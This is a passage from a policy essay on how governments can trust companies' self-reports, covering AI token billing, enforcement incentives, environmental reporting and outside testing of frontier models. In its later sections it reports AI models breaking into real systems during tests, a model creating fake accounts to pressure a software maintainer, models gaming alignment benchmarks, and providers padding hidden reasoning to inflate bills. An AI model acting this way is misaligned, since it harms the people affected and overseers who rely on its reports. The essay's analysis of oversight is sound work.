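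profit = price per token × tokens reported − cost per token × tokens generated

so each extra token it reports brings in money and costs nothing to generate.

They then asked whether it would solve the problem to make providers disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, so that customers could challenge an implausible split. They proved that finding the longest split that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. But a provider can overcharge without finding the longest one. In tests on 600 prompts with a small open model, a provider using a simple shortcut could overcharge customers by up to 11.2 percent when the model could choose quite unlikely tokens, and by 0.28 percent under the strictest of three settings. The tests also used a high level of randomness, more typical of creative writing than of reviewing benefit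 claims.

They propose charging by the character. They proved that when a bill is the sum of prices for individual tokens, the only way to keep the provider from gaining by misreporting the split is to make each token's price depend on the characters in it. If tokens average four characters, a price of $12 per million tokens becomes $3 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs the same however the provider splits it. The provider's margin would vary from one answer to the next but could stay the same on average.

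Charging by the character works for text that the customer can see, but reasoning models also generate a lot of hidden text. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that the company bills these hidden tokens as output. If 70 percent of Model A's output is reasoning, as in the insurer's request to Larkfield, $2,100 of the agency's $3,200 bill is for text the agency can't read, whether it pays by the token or by the character.

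*CoIn* (2025) proposes that a trusted outside auditor use numerical fingerprints of the hidden tokens to check how many there were and whether they were relevant to the answer. In experiments, this caught inflated counts up to 94.7 percent of the time. But *Token Inflation* (2026) tested CoIn and two other audit methods against dishonest providers, found that all three could fail, and concluded that stronger guarantees need independently verifiable evidence of the computation itself.

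A token count can also be accurate but higher than the task requires. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) points out that a provider could instruct its model to reason for longer than necessary. The model would generate every token on the bill, so auditors who checked only the count would find nothing wrong. Agents raise the same concern because they may call models or tools many times without the customer seeing it.

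This research establishes that providers have an incentive and an opportunity to overcharge. It doesn't establish that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google does so.

### What would an independent price check need?

An agency can learn most of what it needs by testing models on its own work. In the example, running both models on the same 500 files would cost about $290 in tokens and take 50 hours of staff time, at three minutes per answer. This test would usually be enough to tell a model that gets 80 percent right from one that gets 88 percent right. The agency could keep the files and correct answers and rerun the test whenever a new model came out.

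GSA could do this for many agencies at once. USAi already includes an evaluation suite, and standard telemetry could let GSA compare how many tokens different companies' models use on similar tasks. GSA would collect this evidence directly, whereas companies supply the TDR reports themselves.

Competing bids would help if they were for different models. Agencies using OneGov must still follow the normal ordering rules, including getting quotes, according to GSA's *OneGov IT*. But three resellers of ChatGPT can compete only on their own margins and services, because they all sell OpenAI's tokens. The agency could instead ask for a price per 1,000 correctly reviewed files. To cover the tokens, Model A's seller would need to charge at least $400 and Model B's at least $300. The seller would also bear the cost of any unnecessary reasoning by its model.

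The agency also needs its own usage logs. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits and review consumption reports regularly. That is sensible for controlling a budget, but a vendor's consumption report repeats the vendor's own count. An agency that stores its requests and the answers can recount the visible tokens if the developer publishes its token-splitting software. It can also track tokens billed per file. If that number rises from 40,000 to 50,000, the cause could be harder files, a change in the model or padding. Running the 500 test files again would rule out harder files as the cause.

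An agency wouldn't be able to tell from logs that a token count had been too high from the first month. But an inflated count raises the cost per correct file, so an agency that compares models by that cost could avoid the overpriced one without knowing whether its count was accurate.

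## What makes companies report truthfully?

A company that sells tokens earns more if it overcounts them, and a developer avoids expensive obligations if it undercounts its training compute. Many companies would report honestly anyway. Economists' standard model of enforcement applies to those that would lie if it were profitable.

### When does a false report pay?

In the simplest version of the model, a company files a false report when

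gain from the false report > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a large AI company has an annual turnover of $20 billion, and a false statement about a model's risks would save it $20 million in delays and extra testing. The company thinks a regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding out. (These figures are invented.) The table shows the results of applying the maximum fines under California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and includes Larkfield as an example of a smaller company.

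| Law and company | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection | Detection rate needed to outweigh a $20 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, large company | $1 million | $100,000 | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU AI Act, large company | $600 million | $60 million | 3.3% |
| EU AI Act, Larkfield | $23 million | $2.3 million | 88% |

Only the EU fine on the large company deters the false statement. California's cap applies to each violation, so a company that repeated the statement in several documents could owe more. But with a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected fine would match the gain only after 200 violations.

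The EU fine deters less if the gain from a false statement also grows with the company. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, a maximum fine of 3 percent of annual turnover has an expected cost of 0.3 percent of turnover, or about one day's sales. A false statement that let a company release its main model a week early could easily be worth more than that. The Commission's power to keep a model off the market may therefore deter more than the fine. A company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose 5 percent of its annual turnover if it had to withdraw from the EU market for three months.

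In this model, doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the fine. In practice, legislators can raise a fine by changing one number, while better detection takes staff, access and years of work. A larger fine has no effect, though, if the company is sure that nobody will check.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confessions to the model. Suppose the large company in the example faces an expected EU fine of $60 million, and the regulator offers a fixed charge of $59 million to any company that admits a false statement. Confessing now costs slightly less than staying silent, but lying still costs almost as much as before. The regulator saves the cost of catching companies that confess, and those companies pay a known amount instead of risking a larger fine.

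This result assumes that the regulator would catch some of the liars if they didn't confess. If the chance of detection fell to 1 percent, the expected fine would be $6 million and no company would pay $59 million to confess. The regulator could lower the charge to just under $6 million and companies would confess again, but lying would then cost them less than the $20 million they gained from it. So the regulator has to keep investigating companies that don't confess. If the scheme works well, these investigations will find little, and a budget office could mistake them for waste.

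A company deciding whether to report its compute faces a choice similar to that of an offender deciding whether to confess, although reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing. If the company honestly reports that it has crossed the threshold, it takes on the duties that apply above it. The company will weigh the burden of those duties against the risk of staying silent.

### The auditors of Gujarat

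Some of the best evidence on false reporting comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who measured their pollution in three seasons of the year and sent the regulator a report.

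Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor that filed inaccurate readings could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no report could lose its water and electricity. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, they also paid accurate auditors more than inaccurate ones. The other plants kept the old system. Towards the end of the experiment, the researchers repeated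 some of the readings there too, without warning the auditors.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Reports on airborne particles were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit, but repeat measurements found 59 percent above it. Auditors also reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the repeat measurements put only 19 percent in that range. They seem to have written down a number that nobody would question, even for some plants that were much cleaner than reported.

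The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the result. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

Both groups faced the same penalties for polluting. The regulator was willing to use them when it had evidence, and had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. But it gave the audit reports only a cursory review because it didn't believe them. The reform mainly affected the detection half of the model, by making it more likely that a bad reading would reach someone who would act on it.

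The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, repeat measurements alone would be a weak incentive if plants could still reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. This matters for AI because the companies in the White House Accord will choose and pay their own auditors, as the Gujarat plants did.

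The reform did not reduce the number of missing reports. About 30 percent of plants in each group filed no audit, despite the threat of closure. Some had shut down or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others took the risk.

### Methane that the inventory missed

Reports can also be badly wrong even when nobody has lied. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes an inventory of the country's greenhouse gas emissions, based partly on data from companies. For methane from oil and gas, it relies heavily on "bottom-up" estimates, which multiply the amount of equipment by an average leak rate.

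Suppose a region has 10,000 valves and the accepted average is 1 kilogram of methane per valve per day. The estimate is 10,000 kilograms. If 20 of the valves have stuck open and each leaks 1,000 kilograms a day, the true total is about three times as high, although everyone has followed the method correctly. (The numbers are invented.)

Aircraft and satellites can measure methane directly. MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, analysed data from more than 30 flights in 2023 over regions that produced 70 percent of the onshore oil and gas in the contiguous United States. They estimated that the industry there emitted about 8 million tonnes of methane a year, roughly five times the EPA's figure.

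Other measurements show smaller gaps in the same direction. An earlier aerial study, with nearly a million measurements in six producing areas, found about three times as much leakage as the EPA estimated (Connecticut Public, 2024). The MethaneSAT satellite project estimated total oil and gas emissions at 50 percent above two widely used inventories, including the EPA's. A study of satellite images also found that 12 large US urban areas emitted up to 80 percent more methane than the inventory showed (ABC News, 2026).

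The size of the error is much less certain than its direction. MacKay and colleagues found that 1.6 percent of the gas escaped, while the earlier aerial study found 2.95 percent. Yet MacKay and colleagues reported the larger gap, so the two studies must have used different EPA baselines. The 2023 flights also lasted only about two hours each, in daylight, so they could have missed changes over a day or a season.

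Larger fines for false reports would not fix this error, because a company that uses the accepted leak rates hasn't filed a false report. The regulator would have to require companies to correct their estimates when measurements disagree with them. Compute figures could have the same weakness. If the accepted formula leaves out work that every developer does, all the reports will be too low and will still agree with one another.

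### A third of Europe's data centres

The EU already requires reports on the data centres that house AI chips. Under rules adopted in 2024, data centre operators, including cloud companies that supply AI developers, must report energy use, water use and other figures each year to a European database meant to help governments plan. The requirement applies to data centres whose computing equipment has an installed power of at least 500 kilowatts.

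The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which outside consultants prepared, examined the first round of reporting. Only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres (35 percent) had reported. The share was 73 percent in Germany, 15 percent in Ireland and 7 percent in Sweden. Six countries contributed no usable data. One of them, Estonia, had sent ranges instead of exact numbers for three data centres, so the consultants left its data out.

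The 35 percent doesn't measure compliance, because no country could say how many data centres it had, and the consultants couldn't tell how many of the 2,199 were large enough for the rule to apply. At least 101 of the 770 that reported were below the EU threshold, and some of those reported voluntarily. The Commission therefore didn't know how many operators had broken the law, which would have made it hard to penalise them.

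Many of the gaps had ordinary causes. Some operators filed late or had trouble uploading their data, and some national systems weren't ready. More than half of the data centres that reported were colocation centres, which rent space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. Their operators may not have the customers' data, or their contracts may forbid sharing it.

The consultants judged 76.8 percent of the reporting data centres reliable overall, but this figure is hard to interpret because only 68.7 percent passed one of the individual checks, which compared the energy a centre used with its installed power. Some centres reported more energy than they could have used by running at full power all year. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the assessment, mentioned reports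 in which the computers used more energy than the whole building. Such cases made up about 1 percent of the figures checked.

These checks can only catch implausible numbers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, so a lower number is better. An operator that reported a PUE of 1.3 when the true value was 1.5, for example, would pass because both values are normal.

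Outsiders can't do much to help, because the 2024 rules keep figures for individual data centres confidential. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) found that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope had proposed the confidentiality clause, and that the Commission added it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. Sources close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that it feared operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. A regulator that could enforce the duty to report would have less reason to fear this.

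Keeping the data secret does not seem to have persuaded operators to cooperate. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) reports that confidentiality concerns also compromised the second round of reporting. The Netherlands published its data more openly than any other member state, which exposed continuing problems with data quality.

In September 2026 the Commission announced public labels for data centres, with grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. Parliament and the member states then had two months to object, according to The National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). The database is due to produce the first labels by 15 August 2027. National authorities will have time to check the submissions beforehand, but the labels won't show a data centre's total electricity use, as InfoCom's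 *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) points out. The Commission also expects to adopt minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026).

The labels encourage operators to take their reports seriously, but also to make their figures look better than they are. Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) expects the grades to affect access to green finance and public contracts. A PUE of 1.15 earns an A and 1.16 does not, so a tiny change in a reported figure could be worth a lot of money. But in the July draft that Linklaters describes, auditing the data was only an option to be considered in a review due by the end of 2028. False reports may therefore become more profitable well before they become more likely to be detected.

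The Gujarat results suggest an easy first check, which is to see whether unusually many operators report values just under 1.15. If they do, the Commission should measure some of those data centres itself. The pattern wouldn't prove that anyone had lied, since an honest operator might also aim for exactly 1.15. The same check could work for compute estimates just below a legal threshold. However, the EU receives no notices from companies below its threshold, and there may be too few frontier models for a pattern to show.

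### Does reporting help if nobody enforces it?

A reporting requirement can plausibly encourage companies to be truthful even without checks by the regulator. An executive who has to sign a compute figure has a reason to ask where it came from, and the company may build a record-keeping system that it would otherwise have put off. If the figure is false, employees who know the true one can point to a specific false statement. The report also stays on file, so a court or a new government could use it years later. A company that misreports may therefore face some chance of detection even if the regulator never reads the report.

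Evidence from Gujarat counts against the first two arguments. Certified auditors filed false readings even though they could have lost their certification, so putting a professional's name and livelihood behind a report didn't make it true. People inside the system also knew that reports were false, but this made little difference until someone repeated the measurements. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information, and industry had even asked a court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following up on them.

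Executives at a large AI company may have more to lose than a small audit firm, and their engineers may be more willing to speak up. But an employee takes a considerable risk by contradicting an employer. Angelucci and Han, who study corporate crime, note that schemes for employees to report wrongdoing are rare and don't systematically address the company's own penalty. An engineer has little reason to take that risk if the regulator is unlikely to act.

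The EPA's methane inventory is public, so researchers could compare it with their own measurements and show where it was wrong. After MethaneSAT measured emissions nearly four times the EPA's estimate in the Permian Basin, the largest US oil field, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse announced an investigation into the difference, as Gizmodo reported. The EPA's estimate was useful despite being inaccurate, because it was public and outsiders had instruments to test it. Data-centre reports are confidential, and outsiders have no instruments to test them.

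In the incomplete data-centre reports that the Commission received, the largest sites had an average PUE of 1.21, compared with 1.64 for the smallest sites that had to report. But sites below the reporting threshold did slightly better than those just above it, and the consultants suspected that this was because the more ambitious small operators had volunteered to report. Mandatory reporting can be skewed in a similar way when nobody enforces it. If companies with good figures are more likely to file, the reported average will be better than the true one.

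The argument about lawsuits is the hardest to test, because none of these cases includes a lawsuit that depended on an old report. It is plausible for publicly traded companies. Suppose the large company in the first example thinks there is a 5 percent chance that investors will discover its false statement and win $500 million. That adds $25 million to the expected cost, which is more than the $20 million gain and far more than California's fine.

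But a lawsuit needs a statement that someone can prove false. A missing report contains no statement, and an estimate that follows an accepted method may be wrong without being a lie. The contractor who writes a cooler's part number in an unusual way hasn't deceived anyone either. Even if a company clearly lied, investors would need the records behind the figure, such as chip logs and job schedules, and the company may have deleted them by then. Requiring companies to keep those records for several years would be fairly cheap, and would make a report that nobody read at first more useful later.

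## How does overseeing AI differ from checking prices?

GSA's experience with sales reports is only a partial guide to AI oversight. A price is much simpler than a claim about safety, and an agency can usually find out what it paid. But a regulator of frontier AI would receive reports from a few companies, rather than the thousands of contractors that report to GSA, so it could read most of what they sent.

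| | Government prices | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who else holds the true figure | The agency that bought the item has an invoice | Customers have their own bills, but nobody outside the company has the full compute figure |
| What a false report would gain | A higher benchmark for the next negotiation, if reported prices are too high | Lighter duties, if reported compute or reach is too low |
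| Units | Dollars per item, with inconsistent names for the items | FLOP and tokens, with inconsistent rules for counting them; none for safety |
| Who reports | Thousands of contractors | A handful of developers |
| How soon errors show | When somebody compares invoices, possibly years later | Possibly only after an incident |
| Cost of an error | An overpayment | Often nothing, occasionally serious harm |
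| Legal tools | Contract audits and the False Claims Act | Information requests, evaluations of the model and fines |

### Invoices, units and penalties

An agency that paid $57 for a cooler has an invoice. GSA decided in 2016 that it couldn't collect enough of these records from across the government, but an auditor who doubts one contractor can still check its reports against fifty invoices. A training run has no buyer who could supply such a record. The electricity company and the chip seller each hold some of the evidence, and the developer holds the rest.

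In this respect compute reports resemble the commercial prices that contractors used to disclose to GSA, which had no other way to learn what the hotel chain paid for its chairs. GSA gave up those prices in exchange for sales figures that government buyers already had, though in scattered form. A regulator that gave up compute reports would also have no records of its own to replace them.

API sales are easier to check than compute. A regulator could ask 20 of Larkfield's 40,000 customers for their June bills and compare them with Larkfield's entries. If the regulator chose the 20 from Larkfield's list, it would catch wrong amounts but not missing customers. It couldn't check Larkfield's internal use this way, because nobody outside the company has a bill for it.

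The incentives differ too. A contractor that overstates one price hardly moves the median in GSA's pricing tool, whereas a developer just over a compute threshold could appear to be under it by changing one number. Sales figures are harder to understate safely, because a company that wants to downplay its reach to a regulator usually still wants to show investors high sales. A regulator given a lower figure than investors were could ask the company to explain the difference.

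Prices and compute are both measured in units that everyone understands, but it can be hard to decide which product or model a figure belongs to, as when a cooler has three part numbers or one model trains another. Safety has no such unit, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. For example, a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark. Cotra thinks outside evaluators have a valuable role, but worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" implies more than the science can yet support.

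The small number of developers removes one of GSA's excuses, since an official could read every compute notice from five companies in a day or two. Checking the evidence behind the notices could take much more reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates the scale. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case from January. It then searched 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed without finding another case as serious as the first four. A regulator could also use AI to read records on this scale, but would have to consider whose model to use.

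The fourth case also went unnoticed for about seven months, even inside the company that had all the records. Pricing errors can last just as long, but they tend to repeat, so a sample of invoices gives a fair idea of the total. GSA can also accept some errors if its prices are good on average. Paying $2.87 too much for a cooler matters little if the agency gets a bargain on desks. A safety regulator can't offset one dangerous model against ten harmless ones.

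Laws against lying are stronger in procurement. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers, which gives employees a reason to risk speaking up. The act could apply to an AI company that billed an agency for tokens it never generated. It normally wouldn't apply to a false compute figure, because the company isn't asking the government for money.

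AI regulators can partly make up for this by testing the product. Testing a model can reveal dangerous abilities whatever its developer has reported, whereas examining a chair won't reveal what the hotel chain paid for it. Regulators would therefore lose a lot if reports replaced testing.

### Testing without a reporting duty

The United States has so far kept its AI testing but dropped the compute reports required by Executive Order 14110. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration kept it but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI access to their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had made in 2024. By then CAISI had completed more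 than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. It focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

This is fairly weak evidence against displacement, because for most of that time there were no compulsory compute reports to displace anything. The testing is also precarious, because the agreements are voluntary and in May CAISI still had no permanent legal standing. According to Tom's Hardware, one director, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days, reportedly because the White House was concerned about his ties to Anthropic. An agency that needs experts on frontier models will often have to hire them from the companies it tests.

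In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Nobody could have predicted the model's behaviour from its training compute or sales.

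The EU has had both compulsory notices and the power to evaluate models since August 2026, so it is the best place to watch for displacement, but a few months is too little time to see any.

### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, provides the clearest evidence about what an outsider can learn from a company's report. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which present the company's evidence that the danger from its models is low. These reports contain far more than a compute total, so they test self-reporting under favorable conditions.

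Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

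An agency that filed the report without checking it would have reached the same conclusion as METR, but it would have had no good reason to believe that conclusion and no way to notice if the next report was wrong.

METR's October review covered a different part of Anthropic's August report, on whether misaligned models could cause catastrophic harm. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

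The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, and examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring without having read anything false. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, the review relied solely on the internal report, so it independently assessed Anthropic's evidence and added no new tests.

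In November, METR published a much deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free tokens and access to models.

The study found that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Even with accurate figures for Anthropic's training compute, a regulator would probably have seen a steady trend while progress nearly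 doubled in speed.

Anthropic's public report in August put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the internal report was less firm. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

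Outsiders can't repeat most of this analysis. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that the company had "redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to speed up as well. Helping competitors speed up is a serious risk, since METR is concerned that AI development may already be moving too fast. That is a reason not to publish the details, but a regulator could receive them in confidence.

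### How reports could direct testing

Thorough testing takes skilled staff and time, so agencies have to choose what to test. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes using developers' reports to help make that choice. Developers would tell the government about current and planned training runs, including the compute, data and training methods, and about how customers use their models. Officials would consult experts, ask the developer further questions, and then request or carry out more tests if the answers were worrying. For example, if a company reported new biological capabilities, national security experts could propose additional evaluations.

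Suppose developers finish 60 models in a year, six of them dangerous, and an agency has time to test ten with perfect accuracy. (The numbers are invented.) If the agency chose ten at random, it would find one dangerous model on average. If it first used compute reports to narrow the field to 20 models, including five of the dangerous ones, and chose ten of those at random, it would find 2.5 on average.

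How much the reports help depends on the threshold. If the threshold was out of date and the 20 models included only two of the dangerous ones, the agency would again find one, so the reports would not have helped. To discover this, the agency would have to test some of the models that the reports had ruled out. If it used two of its ten tests on those models, it would take about five years on average to find the first dangerous one among them.

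Compute reports may matter less for released models, because companies announce their strongest models and an agency can test those without a report. The argument for reports is stronger for unannounced models. According to The Indian Express, METR learned of three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026, and unreleased models were behind the speedup it measured. A testing programme that waits for releases would miss models like these. If companies had to report large training runs, the agency would at least know that such models existed, and if companies also had to report planned runs, it could prepare its tests before training ended.

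Preparing records for an outside reader can also improve them. While assembling files for METR, Anthropic discovered that its first search for break-ins had missed some transcripts. Without METR, the company might not have gone back to those files so soon.

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, recognise that this system needs a capable recipient. They say the recipient needs information security, technical competence, independence, and the resources and authority to respond, and they call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. Their argument for reporting therefore also supports hiring people who can test models.

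### How reports could replace testing

Handling company filings can displace testing even if no one decides against testing. California's SB 53 gives large developers deadlines for incident reports and for summaries of the risks from internal use, so the office that receives them has a steady supply of documents to log and acknowledge. Optional tests by an agency have no deadline, so an office that is short of staff will probably put them off, and it can still truthfully tell legislators that every company has filed on time.

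Companies also state their own conclusions about risk in their reports. A busy official who reads that the risk is "very low" needs a specific reason to disagree, and finding one may take weeks. METR's criticisms came from people who evaluate models for a living. An agency without such people might adopt the company's conclusion as its own finding, particularly if the report was long and looked candid.

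Testing can also irritate the company. CAISI and the UK institute rely on developers' cooperation, so an embarrassing result could lead a developer to deny them access to its next model. An agency that only collects reports avoids this risk and may look just as active to outsiders.

Outside reviews of reports could also replace tests, which is a less obvious kind of displacement. METR now has much better access than its October reviewers did. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. But Anthropic chooses its evaluators, and those with the lowest tier of access need its approval to publish.

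METR also still has no access to customer data or model architecture, so it probably couldn't check a sales report customer by customer or calculate training compute from the number of active parameters. If a government assumed that embedded evaluators had already checked these figures, nobody would check them.

Company reports seem least likely to replace testing where an institution is dedicated to it. CAISI and the UK institute exist largely to test models, and their staff would have little to do without that work. Outside assessment has also been spreading among companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risk from AI agents used inside the companies.

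California is more exposed because its reports go to an emergency services office, which has to compete with AI companies for people who can evaluate models. Since working on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others on SB 53, one contributor has joined that office, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Which conditions from procurement hold for AI?

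In procurement, sales reports were likely to displace other evidence, partly because the General Services Administration (GSA) waived the old price disclosures in exchange for them and had little else to rely on. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *Alert Memorandum* (2025) says that GSA never set a new benchmark equivalent to the most favored customer price.

This condition mostly doesn't hold for AI. The EU's notice triggers additional duties, and the Commission can evaluate a model whether or not the company has reported it correctly. California had no testing programme to give up. A future law could still make a similar trade, for example by exempting companies that file regular reports from pre-release testing.

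Anthropic already offers a different exchange, in which evaluators get deep access to information that the company doesn't publish. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) lists compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. This exchange doesn't release the company from any legal duty, and six people with access to internal systems may learn more than thousands of readers of a public report. But the public then has to trust an evaluator the company picked.

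GSA's scoring also allowed the pilot to succeed without anyone using the data. The GSA Office of Inspector General notes that in its evaluation for fiscal year 2019, GSA concluded that the data were not helping the government make smarter purchases, yet rated the pilot "on track to meet targets".

This condition could easily hold for AI. Ziosi describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, and an office could claim to be doing this just by counting the reports it received. Testing programmes can have the same problem. CAISI's 40 assessments are an achievement for a small body, but we can't tell from the number alone whether any of them delayed a release or led a company to fix something.

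AI oversight also lacks a benchmark. GSA at least knew what it had given up, but safety regulators have never had an agreed standard for how much evidence is enough. Without one, an agency can reject a weak report only if its staff know the subject well enough to explain what is wrong with it. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey partly because it had studied similar surveys and knew how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. An agency that had done no research of its own would have found this much harder.
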